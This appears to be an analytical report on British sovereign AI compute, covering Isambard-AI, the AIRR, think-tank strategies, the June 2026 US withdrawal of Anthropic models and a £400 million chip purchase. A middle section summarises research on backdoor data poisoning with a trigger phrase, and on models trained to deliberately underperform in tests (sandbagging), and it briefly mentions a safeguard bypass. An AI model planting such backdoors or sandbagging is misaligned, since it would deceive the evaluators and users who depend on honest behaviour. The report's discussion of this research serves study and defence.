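Officials decide who uses the AIRR. The roadmap sets out one track for general use, with short projects and simple applications, and another for longer scientific work on national priorities such as fusion and medicine. AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit get guaranteed shares, which they divide up themselves. The roadmap doesn't give the size of either share.

The principles behind these tracks favour "big bets over small wins", speed, and projects with credible plans. None of them requires larger users to accept more scrutiny, so the government has built the machines without the tiered access that Westgarth and his co-authors suggested. This probably matters little for now, since few users could get enough time to train anything near the frontier. It will matter more when the AIRR reaches 420 exaflops, because the whole system could then complete a GPT-4-scale training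 run in about five days.

*Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that about three quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies, mostly small ones. The machine runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity, and some applicants have asked for ten times the computing time available. Approved users pay nothing. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the Bristol centre, argues that charging would push out socially valuable projects. In a May 2026 survey, 87 per cent of users said they could not otherwise have done their work.

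Free computing also encourages people to ask for more than they would buy, so a long queue overstates what the time is worth to them. A survey of users leaves out everyone who applied and failed, a weakness the London Economics evaluation shares. About two fifths of its respondents credited the AIRR with new innovations, products or services, but nobody can tell how many would have found computing elsewhere. The evaluation found that capacity met demand during the period it studied, but that demand had since begun to approach the limit as the Sovereign AI Unit gave computing time to start-ups.

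Forecasts of national demand are even less reliable. Technopolis, another consultancy working for the government, put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The current figure equals about four million H100s running continuously. Those chips alone would draw around 3 gigawatts, but the roadmap implies that all of Britain's data centres together had about 2 gigawatts in 2025. Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of advanced demand, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million hours a year, little more than 0.1 per cent of current total demand. Either at least one of the estimates is badly wrong or they measure different things.

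### Safety research on Isambard-AI

AISI has used Isambard-AI since the earliest pilots. Its staff use it for everything from daily coding to large training jobs, according to Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026), a draft conference programme. The best-known result is a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the text a model learns from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, examined how many documents an attacker needs.

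Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer because they learn from more text. To test this, the team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable settings inside a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish, into each dataset. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

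At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. So an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents as the model grows. When the team fine-tuned (trained further) a finished model, they also found that raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

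The team chose gibberish, a fairly harmless outcome, because they could measure it during training. They did not show that an attack would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and in their smaller tests the pretraining attacks did not survive it. The study is good evidence about how models pick up a backdoor, but much weaker evidence that anyone could plant one in a commercial chatbot.

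Anthropic explains that earlier studies stayed small because training models from scratch takes so much compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, which makes about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP for all 72 models, or an eightieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The whole of Isambard-AI could do that in a day and a third, and its first 168 chips could have done it in about six weeks.

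It is not clear that the from-scratch experiments ran on Isambard-AI, though. Javier Rando designed and ran them while at Anthropic, with advice from two colleagues there. Souly and colleagues thank the Isambard-AI team without specifying which experiments used the machine, and credit Baskerville, an older public computer in Birmingham, with running others. Hazell recounts that a senior official cited the study at London Tech Week as an example of AISI's work on Isambard-AI. That may describe the whole project fairly, but Anthropic's own computers may have done the largest share of the computing.

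### Compute or access to models

Researchers need their own compute when they have to control the training. The 250-document result came from changing the data and training again, so nobody could have found it by questioning a finished chatbot. The same goes for building models with a known flaw to see whether auditors can find it. AISI could rent a computer for this work. State ownership helps most when the work is too sensitive for a commercial cloud, or when paying customers would outbid a public body for the chips.

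More chips do little to help test closed commercial models, because those models run on their developers' machines. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute published alignment tests that included an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It could test that version only because Anthropic gave it access, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

AISI's work on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test, needed compute and also ran into the problem of access. Its researchers set up a game in which one team tried to catch models that another team had made to underperform. They tried ten detection methods and found none reliable. They concluded that the more effective methods need deep access to the model, which outside evaluators often lack. A developer could provide this access by handing over the model's weights, the numbers set during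 training, but AISI would then need a secure computer large enough to run the model.

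## How much AI capacity Britain needs to control itself

Sovereign AI capacity is a state's ability to run, and where necessary build, the AI it relies on without another state's permission. Britain is far from having it, since most of its best chips and models come from American companies. In practice, Britain needs to work out which losses of access would hurt most and how much capacity would protect against them.

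The Tony Blair Institute published three unsigned papers on national compute after the June 2023 report, and nothing shows how far Westgarth agreed with them.

### Measuring national compute

The first was the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023). The institute commissioned Omdia, a technology research firm, to audit 55 countries on 25 indicators. Some measured hardware, such as installed servers and supercomputer speed. Others measured what the hardware depends on, including reliable electricity, undersea cables and trained staff.

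Britain ranked as an "established power", alongside Canada, France, Germany and Japan. But in 2023 Meta bought 30 times as many H100s as the British government did for the AIRR.

The institute advised advanced countries to build national research clusters with AI companies. It repeated the call for 30,000 GPUs in Britain and still wanted users to show responsible practice in exchange for access. It also suggested giving domestic venture-capital firms preferential access, which they could offer to start-ups as part of an investment deal.

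The institute also argued that countries with compatible laws and values should pool their capacity, as the EU does through its joint supercomputing programme. Finland, for example, shares its LUMI supercomputer with seven other countries and reserves a fifth of it for Finnish companies. The institute meant this advice mainly for countries with little compute, and specifically proposed that advanced countries share quantum computers.

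The Tony Blair Institute extended the audit to 67 countries in November 2024, dropping seven indicators and adding four. Britain had the third-largest stock of servers, but the number had fallen from 2.95 million to 2.7 million in a year. It had installed 127 megawatts of new data centres, compared with 274 in Germany. The institute blamed the planning system, citing a council that refused a data centre because it would spoil the view from bridges over a motorway.

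The fall in servers is weak evidence of decline, because companies often replace many old servers with a few powerful ones. The institute warned that this was making server counts less useful, but thought it was unlikely to explain the British figures. It based this on the ratio of expected growth in spending on servers to expected growth in their number, which is high when a country is buying fewer, more expensive machines. Britain's ratio was 3.11, while those of Switzerland, Ireland and the Netherlands were all above ten. But Japan's was only 3.75, and the institute cited Japan as a country where replacement probably did explain some of the fall. The ratio is also a five-year forecast, so it doesn't help much to explain why servers disappeared the year before.

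The data-centre figures are hard to interpret too. The American figure, 5,796 megawatts, counts data centres announced for the next three years, although the paper's summary describes it as capacity already built. The British figure, 127 megawatts, may also refer to plans if it comes from the same indicator. Malaysia's total is 185 megawatts in one passage and 210 in another. Britain was probably building more slowly than Germany, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact gap.

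Neither indicator is a good measure of AI capacity. Most servers run things like websites, payment systems and office software. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would make up 0.2 per cent of Britain's servers even if each chip counted as a whole server. Megawatts are a better guide because AI chips use so much electricity, but a building's megawatts don't show which chips it holds.

Both indicators also measure where machines are, not who controls them. A data centre that Amazon runs in London counts as British capacity. Yet the institute noted that the CLOUD Act, an American law on access to data, applies to American cloud companies even when their servers are abroad.

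### From public clusters to private data centres

By July 2025 the Tony Blair Institute had decided that Britain "cannot and should not" join the race to train frontier models. The most expensive training runs already cost more than $1 billion and might reach $100 billion by 2030. British industry paid four times as much for electricity as American industry, and Britain had only about 3 per cent of the world's computing power, or 1.8 gigawatts. The institute wanted the country to concentrate on using AI widely in hospitals, schools, government and business. This would still take a lot of computing, because a model has to run on chips each time it answers.

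The institute took its framework from the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which divides compute into three tiers:

- **Sovereign compute**, which the public sector owns or allocates.
- **Domestic compute**, which private companies own and run in Britain.
- **International compute**, which Britain uses through agreements with partners abroad.

The institute said the key question was how much of each tier Britain needed, but it gave no figure for the sovereign tier. Its four reasons for having computing power in Britain mostly support the sovereign and domestic tiers together.

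The first argument was that some data, such as health and defence records, is too sensitive to send abroad. This is a good reason to keep data in Britain, though the CLOUD Act means that an American-owned data centre in Britain only partly solves the problem. The second was continuity, since even friendly countries might serve their own users first if computing became scarce. The third was that Britain would lose influence over AI governance without a credible amount of compute. This is doubtful, because Britain hosted the first AI safety summit and founded its safety institute in 2023, before Isambard-AI existed. The fourth was insurance against AI coming to match skilled people at most mental work, because a country would then need computing power to use it safely and on its own terms.

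The institute then compared three strategies. Britain could leave construction to the market, or the state could invest more than £40 billion and aim for 15 to 30 gigawatts within five years. The institute preferred a middle option: building about ten new AI data centres to bring the country to between 3 and 5 gigawatts within a decade, at little cost to the state.

The £40 billion looks far too low. The institute's own 2024 paper put the cost of a data centre in Singapore at $11.40 a watt, and at that price 15 gigawatts would cost $171 billion. So the ambitious option was even less realistic than the institute suggested. The middle option was below the government's estimate that Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts by 2030. The institute cited this estimate but didn't explain why it was recommending less.

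Most of its recommendations were about planning and electricity, since private companies had the money to build but struggled to get permission and power. A data centre normally needs a "firm" grid connection, which guarantees electricity at all times, and connecting can take a decade. For data centres that can cope with interruptions, the institute proposed a more flexible connection that guarantees electricity 95 per cent of the time. These data centres would have to cover up to 18 days a year by using their own generators or postponing work.

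It also proposed letting companies build data centres next to power stations, and letting councils keep part of the business rates (a tax on commercial property) that new data centres pay. Councils need an incentive like this because even a large data centre employs only about 200 people.

At 700 watts each, the 30,000 H100s proposed in 2023 would draw 21 megawatts, less than a hundredth of the 3 to 5 gigawatts the institute wanted two years later. The two figures don't conflict, because the first was for researchers and the second was for the whole economy. But under the later proposal, private companies would own most of the capacity, and the state would mainly remove obstacles.

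As in 2023, the institute wanted the government to promise to buy British hardware in advance, and it wanted discounted computing for researchers and start-ups. In 2023 and 2024 it had asked users to meet safety conditions in return, but it no longer did.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 Britain lost access to two American models for almost three weeks. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*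 (2026) reported the shutdown within about seven hours of the order. Anthropic's other models kept working.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

The order also cut off people who defend allied countries' computer networks, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. Washington allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The outage ended on 1 July.

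Britain seems to have received no exemption despite its alliance with the United States. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a Telegraph report that ministers spent the weekend asking for one. A source close to President Trump told the newspaper there was "zero chance". A single unnamed source is thin evidence of what the two governments said to each other.

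A state might control the chips, the data centre that houses them, or the model's weights. Separating the three helps show what a British supercomputer could have done about this.

| What a state might control | What Britain has with a public supercomputer | What Washington could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The chips it has already bought | New American chips, spare parts and software updates |
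| Data centre | A building on British soil under British management | Very little |
| Model weights | Open-weight models, and any it trains itself | Closed models such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

After the withdrawal, Britain could not have run either model on Isambard-AI, or even on a machine ten times the size, because it had no copy of the weights. American customers lost the models too, although the United States has most of the world's AI supercomputers.

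The institute's 2025 strategy wouldn't have helped either. In it, the institute had foreseen that allies might keep scarce computing power for themselves, but the United States withdrew the models while computing power was still available. More chips would not have restored access for safety research at the AI Security Institute either. It had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch, but the order, as worded, covered its British staff.

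Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, called the withdrawal "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". It strongly supports having models that no foreign government can switch off, but does little to justify supercomputers alone. His better example is Lumen Sovereign, a coding model that the British company Cosine is training with government backing and planned to deliver in late 2026. Organisations including BT, Lloyds and BAE Systems are helping to shape it. If it works well, its users will have a model under British control, though it would have to be very good to replace Fable 5.

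### How much capacity a fallback needs

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, two academics at Surrey, suggested a cheaper kind of protection in a white paper on the withdrawal. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) explains that they think a frontier model "made in the UK" is an impossible aim. They would rather Britain ran frontier models locally and got guarantees of access from other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. To run a model locally, Britain would have to persuade its developer to allow the weights onto British machines. A developer that fears theft may refuse, and the American government may forbid it.

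Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the obvious fallback. Many of the best are Chinese, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that it might ask its allies to do the same, which would put Britain's main supply and its fallback under the control of one government. This risk is smaller than the risk with a closed model, because Britain could keep running a copy it had already downloaded unless its own ministers chose to stop.

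A fallback for the government's own work might need little hardware. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. If an open model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and the chips reach a tenth of their peak speed, a tenth of Isambard-AI could produce about 270,000 tokens a second. Shared among half a million civil servants, that is around 47,000 tokens each a day, or perhaps 35,000 words.

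This would be plenty for drafting letters and answering questions, but far too little if everyone used AI agents, which can get through millions of tokens on one job. Isambard-AI has little spare capacity, so in an emergency the government would have to interrupt research to free up even a tenth of the machine. The calculation shows why one number for "sovereign compute" is not very helpful. Keeping basic public services going might take a few hundred chips and a good open model, while serving the whole economy would take gigawatts.

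Woodward and Rogoyski argue that, pound for pound, spending on basic security currently protects critical infrastructure better than training an advanced model. The AI-assisted attacks documented so far exploited old weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software.

### The £400 million chip purchase

The British government announced its main purchase of sovereign compute on 8 June 2026, four days before the withdrawal, so the announcement can't have been a response to it. In the UK government's *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026), Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised around £400 million for specialist AI chips and a strategy to develop "sovereign compute capability".

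The £400 million is part of a larger package, which the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) values at more than £1.1 billion. About two thirds of the package is for the new £750 million AIRR supercomputer, and the £400 million comes out of that budget. Most of the rest is for research, training and an investment fund for hardware companies.

The first £150 million is an advance market commitment. The government publishes a specification for a product that isn't yet on sale, and binds itself to buy from companies that meet the specification. Here the product is an inference chip that must outperform the best existing hardware. A further £250 million will buy other specialised chips as they mature. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes the state as an "early customer" for British firms.

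The purchase should make Britain somewhat less dependent on American chip designers. It doesn't give Britain any models, and a British company that designs an advanced chip still needs a foreign factory to make it. The government accepts this dependence. In its plan, it rules out copying "every part of global supply chains" and aims for strength in a few areas that other countries need.

### Buyers, bargaining and public benefit

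People who want more sovereign AI disagree about what it is for. Some think the state is most useful as a guaranteed customer. Investors hesitate to fund new chips or data centres when they don't know who will buy or use them, and a public contract reduces that uncertainty. The institute made this argument in 2025, and the chip purchase puts it into practice.

The state could buy British chips that are worse than Nvidia's and leave researchers to struggle with them. The performance requirement protects against this if officials enforce it. Scale is a bigger limitation. Ministers hope that British firms will win 5 per cent of a trillion-dollar market, or $50 billion. The £400 million is about 1 per cent of that, so it can help a start-up prove its product but can't sustain an industry.

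Hazell reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in June 2026, argued that sovereignty means having enough bargaining power to make your own choices, without owning every layer of the technology. Oliver Ilott, a senior official in his department, wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models. Building bargaining power is much cheaper than self-sufficiency, and Britain has things that others value, including chip designers and the AI Security Institute.

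But leverage works only if the other side would miss what you offer and believes you might withhold it. Britain had both of those assets in June, and they don't seem to have restored its users' access any sooner than anyone else's. Woodward and Rogoyski's agreements between governments would at least settle the terms before a crisis. The two also warn Washington that the mere possibility of being denied access to GPS led Europe to pay for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo.

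Others judge public compute by its benefit to the public. The institute's 2024 paper cites the Ada Lovelace Institute and Common Wealth, a think tank, for the view that companies using public compute should meet safety requirements or contribute to resources that everyone can use. This argument doesn't depend on an ally being hostile or unreliable. A machine that helps scientists find a new drug is worth having even if American models are always available, but it is hard to justify a machine that mostly enriches its users, even if all its chips are British.

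The test matters more as start-ups take a bigger share of the AIRR. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, requesting a total of over 67 million GPU-hours. That would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 17 months. The government responded by doubling the computing time available to start-ups that its Sovereign AI Fund supports.

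The fund also buys shares in some of these companies. The chip designer OLIX was the fifth, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. Shares give taxpayers a return if a company does well, but they don't oblige it to publish its research or submit its models for safety testing. The government could make both a condition of free computing time.
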